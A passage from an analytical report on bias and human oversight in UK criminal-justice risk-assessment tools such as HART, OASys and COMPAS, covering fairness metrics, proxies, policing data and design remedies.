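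Some of his evidence comes from an experiment with Yiling Chen, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), in which people recruited online predicted the behaviour of American defendants. Even when participants could see a risk tool's prediction, they were less accurate than the tool alone, and they could not judge the tool's accuracy or their own. They were also more likely to raise their predictions in response to the tool when the defendant was black. The participants were not trained officials and were not deciding real cases, so the results may not apply fully to a prison or probation office.

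British officials have sometimes used human oversight in the way Green describes. When the Bureau raised concerns about race and the DCS, the Ministry of Justice replied that the tool "is intended to support categorisation decisions, rather than make them". This doesn't answer the concern, because staff with final authority may still accept unfair suggestions. Brown similarly told the Scottish Parliament that professionals never just follow what the system displays. At the time, reviewers had not yet checked whether the overrides had corrected anything.

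One reply to Green is that people may correct tools poorly but still make better decisions than the tools would alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a risk tool's recommendations in some bail cases and not in others. The recommendations did not make the judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate, which supports Green's doubts about combining people with algorithms. But replacing the judges with the tool would have made the decisions worse.

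Green's argument also does not undermine the other reasons for having a human make the decision, such as giving a prisoner a fair hearing. But officials should not use those reasons to reassure people that a tool is safe, because someone can give a prisoner a fair hearing without reliably catching the tool's errors.

Green does not propose leaving decisions to software either. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it. Under that rule, the Ministry would have had to show that staff rejected the right categories, not only that they rejected 20. This test would be demanding but reasonable for a system that helps to decide how much freedom a prisoner has.

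### Ways to improve overrides

The simplest remedy is to ask staff for written reasons, as prisons already do for categorisation decisions. Writing a reason makes staff consider whether they know something new, and it gives a manager something to check. However, if staff have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing becomes easier and automation bias may get worse. An agency could avoid this by asking for a short reason whether staff agree or disagree with the score.

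Free text is also hard to analyse. A short list of reasons for disagreeing, with room for details, would let managers separate new information about a person from mistakes in the record and faults in the software. If LS/CMI users could have selected "the level does not match the score", and someone had monitored the entries, a few dozen identical reports might have exposed the fault years earlier.

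Kent and colleagues want agencies to track the direction of overrides as well as their number, because equal override rates can hide opposite effects on different groups. Suppose staff override ten out of 100 suggested categories for black prisoners and ten out of 100 for white prisoners. If eight of the ten changes for black prisoners are upward and two are downward, and the reverse is true for white prisoners, a net six black prisoners move up and a net six white prisoners move down. Recording the direction of each override would reveal this, but managers would still have to read the cases to find out whether the changes were justified.

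Some tools can direct staff towards the cases that most need their attention. Zilka and colleagues describe one that Kent Police used to decide which minor assaults and public order offences to investigate. An officer answered eight questions, and the software recommended investigating, closing the case until more evidence emerged, or asking a supervisor to review it. A supervisor with 20 uncertain cases has a better chance of examining each one carefully than an officer who must check hundreds. But the software selects the cases for review, so nobody may look closely at a mistake it makes with high confidence.

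The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have staff record a provisional view before they see the score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first, in an online experiment where an AI system gave nutrition advice. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the system only explained its suggestions, but they liked the most effective designs least. That matters in a busy prison, where staff may enter anything to get to the next screen.

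The DCS could show the offender manager the risk information first and the suggested category only after she has chosen her own. She could then change her mind, and the prison service would have a record of both choices. According to the Prison Reform Trust, staff make around 50,000 initial categorisation decisions a year with help from the DCS's violence estimate. If each provisional choice took two extra minutes, the total would be about 1,700 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job across the whole prison service.

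## What bias means in a risk tool and how it is measured

An officer reviewing one case can correct a mistake about that person, but she cannot see that a tool makes the same mistake about hundreds of similar people. Officials rely on their second safeguard, reducing bias against social groups, to deal with these repeated mistakes.

"Bias" in a risk tool commonly means either that the data behind the tool misrepresent how members of a group behave, or that the tool's mistakes fall more heavily on one group than on another. Most published tests measure unequal mistakes, which researchers can do with ordinary criminal justice records. Misleading data are harder to detect and can arise in several ways.

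### Unequal recording of crime

Developers build risk tools from offences that the police know about, and the police find more offences where they look harder. In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales carried out 528,582 stop and searches. According to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025), officers searched black people at 3.8 times the rate for white people. That ratio includes only people who stated their own ethnicity, which is missing from 18% of records. When statisticians filled the gaps with the ethnicity officers had observed, the ratio rose to 4.9. The Mayor of London's *Largest-ever research project on police use of Stop and Search* (2026) gives a ratio of 3.4 for London as of February 2026.

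Officers found something in 29.9% of searches of black people and 28.4% of searches of white people. These similar rates suggest that officers had equally good reasons for searching both groups, but they cover only the people officers chose to search. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 young men, 100 of whom carry cannabis. Officers search 50 men from one group and 250 from the other, and find cannabis on 30% of those searched in each group. Police records will show 15 offenders in the first group and 75 in the second, although men in both groups were equally likely to carry cannabis.

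Researchers at the London mayor's office and King's College London analysed the number of Metropolitan Police searches in 2023, more than 150,000, and the reasons officers recorded for them. Officers recorded vaguer grounds for searching black Londoners, such as wearing concealing clothing or being in a high-crime area. For white Londoners, they more often recorded that the person had admitted having drugs or that someone had seen them stealing. The recorded grounds got worse at busy times of day for black Londoners but not for white Londoners.

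The King's team also estimated how large a gap to expect from deprivation, poor health and other conditions linked to crime. The actual gap was 9% larger, equivalent to more than 4,300 extra searches of black Londoners a year. Even the part of the gap explained by these conditions may be unfair to individuals, since living in a poor area gives an officer no reason to search a particular person.

### Outcomes that depend on the police

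Policing also affects the outcome a tool predicts. The Durham trial, for example, counted any return to custody as reoffending. Home Office figures for the year to March 2025 show 125 searches for every 1,000 black men aged 18 to 34, compared with 24 for every 1,000 white men of that age. If a black man and a white man, both 25, carry cannabis after leaving custody, and these averages apply to them, the black man is about five times as likely to face a search that could return him to custody and so count as reoffending.

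Searches led to 78,746 arrests that year, roughly a tenth of all arrests, so unequal searching can explain only part of any ethnic gap in arrest rates. OASys predictors also use a stricter outcome, proven reoffending, which may matter. Lymperopoulou (2025), in *Ethnic inequalities in the criminal justice system*, found that courts in England and Wales convicted minority ethnic defendants at similar or lower rates than white British defendants. A tool that counted every charge as an offence would therefore include relatively more minority ethnic people whom the courts did not convict.

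A conviction still depends on earlier choices by the police. An officer who finds cannabis on someone may settle the matter with a community resolution, an informal agreement that is neither a conviction nor a caution. If another officer charges someone else for the same conduct, only the person charged will appear in the data as a reoffender.

### Proxies

A model that leaves out ethnicity can still use information about it. If most people in a district are black, their postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, and a machine-learning model can combine many weaker proxies. Kent and colleagues give HART as an example of a complex model that could learn racial patterns in this way. Its data on past offending could contain such patterns, since a record of drug possession partly reflects how often police have searched someone.

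Criminal records are the hardest case because they are also among the best predictors of reoffending. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, object to calling them a proxy for race. By their definition, a criminal record would be a proxy only if race alone predicted reoffending as well as race and record together. It did not among the 34,794 people they studied, who were under federal supervision in the United States. Criminal records accounted for much of the link between race and later arrest, and for about two-thirds of the difference in average risk scores between black and white people.

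This is good evidence that a criminal record has predictive value of its own. It does not rule out the possibility that a record predicts arrest partly because the same police practices led to both. Skeem and Lowenkamp accept that criminal records reflect both people's behaviour and officials' choices about whom to arrest and charge, and that researchers dispute how much each contributes.

### Feedback from earlier decisions

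A risk rating can affect the data that later ratings rely on. In Durham, a high HART rating ruled a suspect out of the diversion programme. That made prosecution more likely, and a conviction would have counted against him in later assessments.

Court decisions can have a similar effect without any tool. Lymperopoulou found that defendants from most minority ethnic groups were more likely than white British defendants to be held on remand (in custody before trial). People on remand tended to receive harsher sentences. After allowing for factors such as the seriousness of the offence and previous convictions, she found that defendants in the black groups were between 9% and 19% more likely to go to prison. Her study did not examine risk tools. But if a tool or an assessor later treats a previous prison sentence as a sign of danger, the disparity will carry over into the new assessment.

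Feedback can also make a group look safer than it is. As with DASH, a correct high-risk rating looks like a false alarm if it leads to help or supervision that prevents the offence. A model retrained on those data will rate similar people as low risk. Kent and colleagues point out that distinguishing a mistaken rating from a successful intervention would require an expensive randomised trial.

### Three tests of fairness

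To find out whether a tool's mistakes fall unequally, researchers compare its scores with recorded reoffending in each group. They commonly use three tests:

- **Equal calibration:** people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.
- **Equal false positive rates:** among people who do not reoffend, the tool flags the same share of each group as high risk.
- **Equal false negative rates:** among people who do reoffend, the tool fails to flag the same share of each group.

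Calibration matters most to a probation officer who needs to know what a score means. Kent and colleagues call it critically important because if "high risk" meant one thing for men and another for women, staff would have to adjust each score themselves. For someone who is both male and black, they write, the adjustment would be pure guesswork. A man who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is his chance of being wrongly flagged.

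Skeem and Lowenkamp treat calibration as the main test of bias, following professional standards for educational and psychological tests. On this view, a higher average score for black people does not show that a tool is biased, because poverty and unequal opportunities may have led to a real difference in risk. They treat the consequences as a separate moral question, and accept that people could reasonably object to using a tool that measured risk perfectly.

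### Why the tests conflict

An agency might hope to pass all three tests, but it usually can't if recorded reoffending rates differ between groups. The reason is a formula that follows from the definitions:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- **FPR** is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- **p** is the share of the whole group with a recorded reoffence.
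- **PPV**, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- **FNR** is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.

If a tool either flags a person or does not, a flag means the same thing in two groups when their PPVs are equal. For example, two invented groups of 1,000 people each have recorded reoffending rates of 40% and 20%. In both, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend.

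| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 440 | 720 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 10% |

In Group A, 400 people reoffend and the tool flags 240 of them. Since 60% of flagged people reoffend, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones, or 160 in total. The tool therefore wrongly flags 160 of the 600 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 26.7%. In Group B, it wrongly flags only 80 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, a rate of 10%. The formula gives the same results: 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 for Group A, and 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 for Group B.

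The agency could reduce Group A's false positive rate to 10% by flagging fewer of its members. But if the share of flagged people who reoffended stayed at 60%, the tool would miss 310 of the group's 400 reoffenders, instead of 160. In practice, a stricter threshold would probably make the remaining flags more reliable, so the tool would miss fewer than 310. But flagged people in Group A would then be more likely to reoffend than flagged people in Group B.

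Kent and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Jon Kleinberg and others that a tool can combine calibration with equal error rates only in highly constrained circumstances, such as when the groups have identical reoffending rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Neither is likely in criminal justice, so an agency has to decide which inequality matters most.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in the United States. Officials in Broward County, Florida, mainly used its scores to decide whom to release before trial. Journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants the police had arrested again within two years. Their paper, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), treated any score above "low" as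 a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because it wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants and missed white reoffenders more often than black ones. Larson and colleagues also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after allowing for previous crimes, later reoffending, age and sex.

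Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the unequal error rates were related to different recorded reoffending rates. It judged the tool by whether a given score meant the same for both groups, and argued that it did. ProPublica's figures broadly support this. Similar shares of flagged defendants reoffended in both groups, and black defendants reoffended at higher rates than white defendants in every risk category, so the scores did not exaggerate black defendants' risk of arrest. Applying the formula to the figures in the table gives recorded reoffending rates of about 52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With a gap that large, any tool whose flags were equally reliable for both groups would have had unequal error rates.

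ProPublica and Northpointe were therefore each right by their own test of fairness. ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than their white counterparts to be wrongly labelled high risk, but this did not mean that a better-designed tool could have avoided the disparity. Northpointe could explain the disparity, but its explanation did not justify using the scores to detain people. Its defence also relied on arrest records, which may reflect unequal policing.

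The same data show a clearer failure of calibration between men and women. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. An official who assumed that "high" meant the same risk for both sexes would have overestimated how likely the women were to reoffend. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

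### Detention and offers of help

Kent and colleagues argue that the right balance of errors depends on what happens to the person flagged. They would tolerate more false positives when a tool helps decide who gets extra protection from domestic abuse than when it helps decide who stays in custody before trial.

For detention, equal false positive rates are the most suitable test, because each false positive may be a person locked up for an offence he would not have committed. The invented tool fails this test badly. Among people who would not offend, those in Group A are more than two and a half times as likely to be detained as those in Group B. The agency could equalise the rates by setting a different threshold for each group. But if the groups were ethnic, it would then detain one man and release another with the same score because of their ethnicity, which in the UK would probably be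 direct race discrimination.

A safer approach is to reduce wrong detentions in both groups. If 90% of flagged people reoffended and the tool still flagged 60% of reoffenders, the false positive rates would fall to 4.4% for Group A and 1.7% for Group B. Group A's rate would still be about 2.7 times Group B's, but the tool would wrongly flag about 27 of its members instead of 160. Few real tools are nearly this accurate, which is a strong reason not to base detention on a flag alone.

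When a tool is used to offer help, equal false negative rates usually matter more, because false negatives are the people who needed help and did not get it. The invented tool is fair by this test because it misses 40% of reoffenders in each group, so an agency could reasonably use it to offer places on a voluntary course. False positives can still do harm if places are scarce, since someone who would not have reoffended may take the place of someone who would.

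But help is not always voluntary. Skeem and Lowenkamp note that people rated high risk may get more services but also closer supervision, and that refusing a service can break the terms of their release. For someone on licence in England, that could mean a return to prison, so the agency should look at false positives as well. A high HART rating took away the chance of diversion, so the people harmed by a mistake were again the false positives. To choose a test, the agency needs to know whether a flag gives a person something or takes something away, not just that the programme is called "help".

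### What recorded outcomes cannot reveal

All three tests compare scores with the official record of who reoffended, so they cannot on their own detect any bias in that record.

Suppose police records show that 200 of 1,000 people in one group reoffended, and 100 of 1,000 in another. The two groups may have reoffended at the same rate, with 300 people reoffending in each, but the police caught 200 in the first and only 100 in the second. Or the first group may have reoffended at twice the rate of the second, with 300 people reoffending compared with 150, and the police caught two-thirds of the reoffenders in each. Each person's record and score could be the same in both cases, so every test would give the same result.

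A tool could pass the calibration test by reproducing the bias in the records. If it gave everyone in the first group a score of 20% and everyone in the second 10%, its predictions would match the records perfectly. Unequal false positive rates might prompt someone to investigate, but they would not show whether policing or behaviour was the cause. Adding more cases would not help if the police had recorded them in the same way.

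Evidence about recording has to come from other sources. Researchers can survey people about offences they have committed or suffered, whether or not the police found out. The London researchers read the grounds that officers gave for each search and learned something they could not have learned from arrest figures. People may lie in surveys, though, and officers may choose their words carefully.

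Choosing a different outcome to predict can also reduce the problem. Kent and colleagues suggest that unequal recording affects good tools less when they predict violence. Drug possession often comes to light only because an officer decides to search someone, while a stabbing victim is likely to go to hospital. Serious violence is therefore a better outcome for comparing ethnic groups, but records of it are still incomplete because many victims of domestic abuse never report it.

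## Design choices meant to reduce bias

The developers of a risk tool choose which facts it uses, which outcome it predicts and which mistakes it should avoid most. These choices can reduce bias, though most have drawbacks and some can make the bias worse. Durham's HART is the best-documented British example, because Urwin's thesis lists all the tool's inputs and counts its mistakes.

### How the developers built HART

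HART was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether a suspect is under 25 and whether the police arrested them in the past year. Each path through the questions ends in a forecast. To build each of HART's 509 trees, the software took a random sample from about 104,000 custody events and a random selection of the 34 inputs. It then looked for the questions that best separated suspects who went on to commit serious offences, lesser offences or none. Trees built from different data make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the votes are added up.

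Most of the inputs described a suspect's offending: how many offences of each type the police had recorded, how recent they were, and how old he was at the first. The others were his age and sex, the current offence, the number of intelligence reports about him, and two descriptions of the area where he lived. Ethnicity was not an input.

### Leaving out ethnicity

A model without data on ethnicity cannot give two otherwise identical people different scores because of their ethnicity. According to its publication *Data science*, Avon and Somerset Police uses no protected characteristics, a legal category that includes age and sex as well as ethnicity.

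The force has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013, some of which only forecast demand for its services. Zilka and colleagues describe one in their 2022 survey that scores offenders from 0 to 100, combining the likelihood of another offence with the harm it could do. Another model estimates how likely someone is to become a victim. The force denies that its models assess how likely anyone is to commit a crime, and says they provide a risk score to aid professional judgement. That distinction is hard to follow if the survey is right about what the offender score includes.

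Jonathan Dowey, a manager at the force, told the local news outlet The Bristol Cable (2020) that the police had not noticed any ethnic bias and that they reviewed the models' accuracy every quarter. The force did not publish these reviews, so outsiders could not check them, and good overall accuracy would not rule out ethnic bias.

Proxies can remain even when a force follows this policy strictly. The Bristol Cable (2026) reports that two Avon and Somerset models for identifying children at risk of exploitation used rent arrears, housing support and free school meals. These factors may well be linked to exploitation, but they also correlate with ethnicity if some ethnic groups in the city are poorer than others. The models could also miss children from well-off families, who have fewer of these entries in council records.

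*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much racial disparity can remain in tools that do not use race. It calculated scores on four tools, including Britain's OGRS3, for 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas. On average, black people's OGRS3 scores were only about 0.5 percentage points higher than those of white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records.

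But people with equal numbers of arrests may not have offended equally often. Ten arrests correspond to 200 offences if the police make an arrest for 5% of offences, but only 100 if they make one for 10%. The researchers used national surveys to estimate arrest rates for each group, and added simulated offences to people's records for those that had not led to arrest. When they matched black and white people on this fuller record, the OGRS3 gap grew to about 4.5 points. For the other three tools, the gap ranged from about 4.7 to 10.7 points.

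The gap persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions, but it depends on simulated offences and American arrest patterns, so it is not an estimate for England and Wales. It does show that a tool can look almost fair when researchers compare people by arrests, and much less fair when they compare them by offending.

Leaving ethnicity out of a model can increase a disparity. Suppose the police in one city search black men so often that many of those they catch only use cannabis, while most of the white men they catch also deal or fight. Among men with a drug record, 20% of black men and 40% of white men later commit a violent offence. If the groups are the same size, a model that cannot tell them apart will give everyone with a drug record a score of 30%. It overestimates the black men's risk by ten percentage points and underestimates the white men's by the same amount. A model that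 used ethnicity would give each group the right score.

Developers can leave ethnicity out of a model and still use it for testing. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) describes experimental models built for a Ministry of Justice research project using data on 274,811 people. The researchers looked for proxies for ethnicity and found no large correlation between it and any of the models' inputs. This is reassuring about each input on its own, but 40 weak proxies may together reveal a great deal about someone's ethnicity. A stronger test would measure how well all the inputs together predict it.

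### Leaving out suspect inputs

Developers can also remove data that reflects poverty or police attention more than a person's behaviour. In Durham, the dispute was about two inputs HART used to represent where suspects lived: the first half of their postcode and a code from Mosaic, the data company Experian's system for sorting people into social types by area.

*A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, quotes HART's own researchers warning of a feedback loop. If the police concentrated on high-risk postcodes, they would arrest more people there, and those arrests would go into later versions of the model. The researchers planned to remove one of the two location inputs. The news article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reports that this was the main postcode field, which would have left Mosaic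 in place.

Mosaic then became a bigger embarrassment for the force. According to Fair Trials, one of its types, "Crowded Kaleidoscope", described multicultural families in cramped flats and came with the names Abdi and Asha. Another category was "Asian heritage". Urwin defended the force in the BBC's *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*, saying it had worked with Experian to understand local communities better. Big Brother Watch (2019) later found through freedom of information requests that Durham had dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the group publicised its use in 2018. If the force also carried out the earlier plan to remove the other location input, neither remained.

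About 97% of people arrested in Durham are white, so HART's location inputs probably worked more as proxies for poverty than for ethnicity. Urwin found that forecasts differed significantly between postcodes, but this does not show that the postcode itself caused the difference, since people arrested in some areas may have longer records. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of HART's mistakes with and without the location inputs, so it is unclear how much removing them helped.

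HART's count of intelligence reports about a suspect was arguably a worse input. It ignored whether the reports were reliable, so a rumour counted as much as a witness's account. People with a low forecast had fewer than two reports on average, compared with 47 for a moderate forecast and 71 for a high one. Someone the police already watched closely could therefore look more dangerous because officers kept filing reports about them. A count of past stop and searches would have a similar flaw, since most searches find nothing. Avon and Somerset Police say they try to avoid flags that rely on officers' opinions without specific criteria.

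Leaving unproven information out of a model may reduce its accuracy very little. Setchi and colleagues obtained police records from Greater Manchester and the West Midlands of dropped charges and incidents that led to no charge. Adding these to their model did not improve its predictions, although the records covered only about 8% of the people in the study. The researchers left out domestic callouts, partly for ethical reasons, but thought they might have improved the predictions. A callout may be the only record of violence if the victim is too frightened to give evidence. Excluding callouts protects people from false reports but makes some abusers harder to identify.

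Zilka and colleagues (2023) suggest, as a compromise, that developers could give less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest varies most between groups, and full weight to arrests for other offences.

### Predicting a different outcome

Removing suspicions from a model's inputs achieves little if the outcome it predicts still depends on them. West Midlands Police developed a model to help staff choose which offenders to manage closely. West Midlands PCC's *IOM Model Answers* (2019) explains that the model predicted who would move into a "high harm" group, which the force defined with a separate harm score. Staff later asked for the harm score to include people under investigation but not charged. West Midlands PCC's *Internal RFSDi IOM Evaluation* (2023) reports no suggestion of using this information in the predictive model.

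But if the model's definition of high harm still came from the score, the model would still have been influenced by suspicions and would partly have predicted whom the police would suspect. The force could prevent this by having the model predict a version of the score that excludes suspicions. Setchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the force was still testing both the score and the model.

HART had the same weakness, because it counted arrests that never led to a conviction. Setchi and colleagues chose a much stricter outcome, counting only convictions for non-sexual violence that caused death or serious harm, and excluding driving offences. Proactive police searches affect this outcome less than they affect drug arrests.

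The Texas simulation gives some support for predicting violent arrests rather than all arrests. Two of the scores came from the same American tool, one predicting any new arrest and the other a new violent arrest. After the researchers allowed for offences that had not led to arrest, the gap between black and white people was 7.1 points on the general score and 4.7 on the violence score. They thought arrests for drugs and drink-driving probably explained the larger gap. A violence score is therefore likely to be less biased, but its gap is still substantial, partly because earlier arrests are still inputs.

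A stricter outcome also gives developers fewer cases to work with. Only 4.2% of the people in the Ministry's study committed serious violence in nine years. At a threshold consistent with the existing serious-violence score, roughly one in five of the men flagged later committed serious violence. Conviction records also omit violent people whose victims withdraw their complaints, so a model built on these records may underestimate the risk from similar people.

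### Weighting errors by their cost

An ordinary measure of accuracy counts every mistake equally. Developers can instead give some mistakes more weight, so that the model makes fewer of them but more of other kinds. In a random forest, they can do this by including extra examples of a rare outcome in the sample for each tree. This could reduce bias if an agency gave a high weight to wrongly labelling people dangerous.

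Durham police chose the opposite priority, which was to avoid low forecasts for people who went on to commit serious offences. Urwin tested the resulting forecasts on 14,882 custody events from 2013. The table shows her figures as rounded shares of all cases.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offences only | No new offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
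| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% | 51.0% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
| Total | 11.9% | 48.4% | 39.8% | 100% |

Barnes's figure of 98% accuracy at avoiding the worst mistake is based on the people HART forecast as low risk, 2.4% of whom committed a serious offence. That differs from the share of serious offenders whom HART rated as low risk, which was about 6%, or 108 people. HART rated another 41% of serious offenders as moderate risk.

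The 98% is also less impressive than it sounds, because rating every suspect low would have been 88% accurate by the same measure. Still, identifying a group with a serious offence rate of 2.4%, compared with 12% among all suspects, is a real achievement.

The drawback was a larger number of forecasts that were too high, which Urwin calls "cautious errors". These made up 25.8% of all forecasts, compared with 11.4% that were too low.

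Cautious errors fall unevenly across the population, on people who resemble serious offenders in the data but do not commit serious offences. People with a high forecast were 25 years old on average, while those with a low forecast were 34. Men made up 94% of the high group and 77% of the low group. Urwin did not report errors separately by age, sex or ethnicity, but extra caution can widen a gap between groups.

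Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool gives each person a score of 60%, 40% or 10%. Group A is 1,000 young men from a heavily policed district, of whom 100 score 60%, 300 score 40% and 600 score 10%. Group B is 1,000 older people, of whom 50 score 60%, 50 score 40% and 900 score 10%. An agency at first flags only people who score 60%, then becomes more cautious and also flags those who score 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
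|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged at first | 40 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged after the change | 220 | 50 |
| False positive rate at first | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| False positive rate after the change | 28.9% | 5.8% |

The change allows the agency to identify 140 more people who will reoffend. It also wrongly flags 210 more people, 180 of them in Group A. Group A's false positive rate was about twice Group B's before the change and is about five times Group B's after it. Nobody at the agency intended this, and the tool's scores have not changed. The gap widened because Group A had more people just below the old threshold. If some of them scored 40% because of unreliable intelligence reports, lowering the threshold would also increase the harm from those reports.

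Wrong flags are much more common than preventable stabbings. Lawrence Sherman told the University of Cambridge that for every suspect who kills someone on bail, the police hold tens of thousands of non-violent suspects longer than necessary. Some people think that protecting the public justifies the extra wrong flags, and a suspect who loses a place on a diversion programme does suffer less than the victim of a stabbing. Under ALGO-CARE, the checklist by Oswald and colleagues, forces should consider the justification for a precautionary approach. To do this properly, a force would have to publish the weight it gave to each kind of mistake and the groups on which the extra mistakes fell.

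### Separate models for women and men

Women with criminal records are less likely than men to commit serious violence. A model built mostly on men's records may therefore overestimate women's risk, as COMPAS did in Florida. The simplest remedy is to give women a lower baseline, so the same record produces a lower score. This is enough only if each fact in the record affects risk equally for both sexes.

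Setchi and colleagues found that youth was a strong predictor of serious violence for men but a much weaker one for women. Alcohol and relationship problems mattered more for women. They compared a combined model, a version weighted to allow for the small number of women, and separate models for each sex. The combined model performed worst for women, and the weighted version had to be more complex. The researchers chose separate models, which were also easier to explain.

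HART used a single model with sex as one of its inputs. A random forest can learn that age matters less for women, but only if the data include enough women. Avon and Somerset's policy of using no protected characteristics rules out both approaches. A force that leaves out sex in order to treat people equally may overestimate the risk of every woman it scores.

The main weakness of separate models is a shortage of data. Women made up 9.3% of the people in the Ministry's study, and 1.9% of those women committed serious violence. That is about 490 women, roughly 70 of whom would have been in the data reserved for the final test. Of the women flagged by the women's model, 8.9% went on to commit serious violence in the data used to build it, compared with 4.5% in the final test. Setchi and colleagues attribute the fall to the small test group. A separate model can remove a consistent bias against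 women and still be too unreliable to support decisions about individual women.

### Recalibrating by group

If a score of 30% means a 20% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, developers can recalibrate each group's scores to match what happened. To do this, they need the model's original scores, the later outcomes and each person's group. In the earlier example of men with drug records, recalibration by ethnicity would lower the black men's scores to 20% and raise the white men's to 40%.

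Recalibration would correct a bias if the recorded outcomes were accurate. But if the police caught a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, a difference in policing would appear in the scores as a difference in risk. Before recalibrating, the agency would need independent evidence that its records were equally complete for both groups.

Recalibrating scores by ethnicity would also face a serious legal obstacle. Under the Equality Act 2010, a public body discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably because of race, and it generally cannot defend this by showing a good reason. A white man whose score rose from 30% to 40% because of his ethnicity could argue that this was direct discrimination, especially if the new score kept him in prison. The Act allows proportionate "positive action" to help a disadvantaged group, but an agency would struggle to persuade a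 court that detaining one man for longer was a proportionate way to help another. No UK court seems to have decided the point, and no UK agency appears to have published a tool recalibrated by ethnicity. Oswald and colleagues leave open whether using ethnic origin as an input could ever be justified.

The Act's rule on direct discrimination covers sex as well, so a man could make a similar complaint about separate models for men and women. Probation and prison predictors have nevertheless used sex for years. The best defence is probably that men and women with the same record are not in comparable situations, because their risks differ. The same argument would be much weaker for ethnicity, since unequal policing may have created the recorded difference.

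Using ethnicity only to test a tool is legally safer, because it changes nobody's score. Public bodies also have a reason to test, since the public sector equality duty requires them to have due regard to equality. If an agency found that drug records overstated black men's risk, it could reduce the weight of those records for everyone. This would be less precise than scoring each ethnic group separately, but two men with the same record would still get the same result.

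Such tests are useful only if the agency publishes enough detail. Setchi and colleagues compared false positive rates for five ethnic groups, adjusting for age, other characteristics and how often each group was convicted of serious violence, and found no differences beyond statistical uncertainty. A higher recorded rate of violence is one of the main reasons a tool wrongly flags more people in one group, and that rate may partly reflect policing. Adjusting for it can show that the model added no further bias, but it also removes from the comparison much of the inequality that a wrongly flagged person would complain about. The researchers did not publish the unadjusted rates, so readers cannot see how large that inequality was.

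### Retraining on newer data

A model built on old records preserves old patterns of crime and policing. If the police once concentrated on one estate and have since stopped, a model built before the change will keep rating the estate's residents as unusually risky. Rebuilding the model with newer cases, known as retraining, can remove this bias.

On newer cases, HART's accuracy fell most for people who committed serious offences. When the developers built HART, they estimated that it would give 73% of these people a high forecast, but it did so for only 53% in the 2013 cases. It gave more high forecasts overall in 2013 because more suspects had the characteristics it already associated with high risk. Urwin describes this as HART responding to changes in crime by becoming more cautious, but the model could not adapt unless the developers retrained it, which they had begun doing by 2017.

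Predicting a rarer outcome to reduce one source of bias can make a model's data more outdated. Even a newly trained model relies on old data, because developers must wait to see whether people reoffend. HART's developers waited two years, so their newest usable cases were always at least two years old. The Ministry's study needed nine years of follow-up to collect enough cases of serious violence, so its data described people as they were at the start of 2015.

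Successful interventions can also make a retrained model underestimate risk. HART identified people at moderate risk for Durham's diversion programme, Checkpoint. Suppose 60% of them would normally reoffend, but the programme cuts this to 30%. A model retrained on the results would treat similar people as half as risky and might forecast them as low risk. They would then no longer qualify for Checkpoint, and their reoffending rate could return to 60%.

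Retraining a model on outcomes changed by an intervention can also create bias between groups. If officers offered Checkpoint mainly to white suspects, its help would lead fewer of them to reoffend, and the retrained model could learn through proxies that white suspects were safer.

Durham's randomised trial of Checkpoint offered a possible solution. Researchers were comparing people with a moderate forecast who received the programme with similar people who did not. The developers could have retrained HART on the comparison group to reflect what happened without the help that HART was supposed to allocate. However, there would have been far fewer cases, and prosecution may itself have affected what those people did next.

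Probation staff cannot easily create an unsupervised comparison group, because leaving dangerous people unsupervised for research would be unacceptable. Setchi and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not reflect the extra supervision and support the riskiest people receive. Recording how closely staff supervised each person would help a little. But staff supervise people closely because they consider them dangerous, so developers would struggle to separate the effect of the supervision from the risk that led to it.

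## What tests of the probation and prison predictors have found

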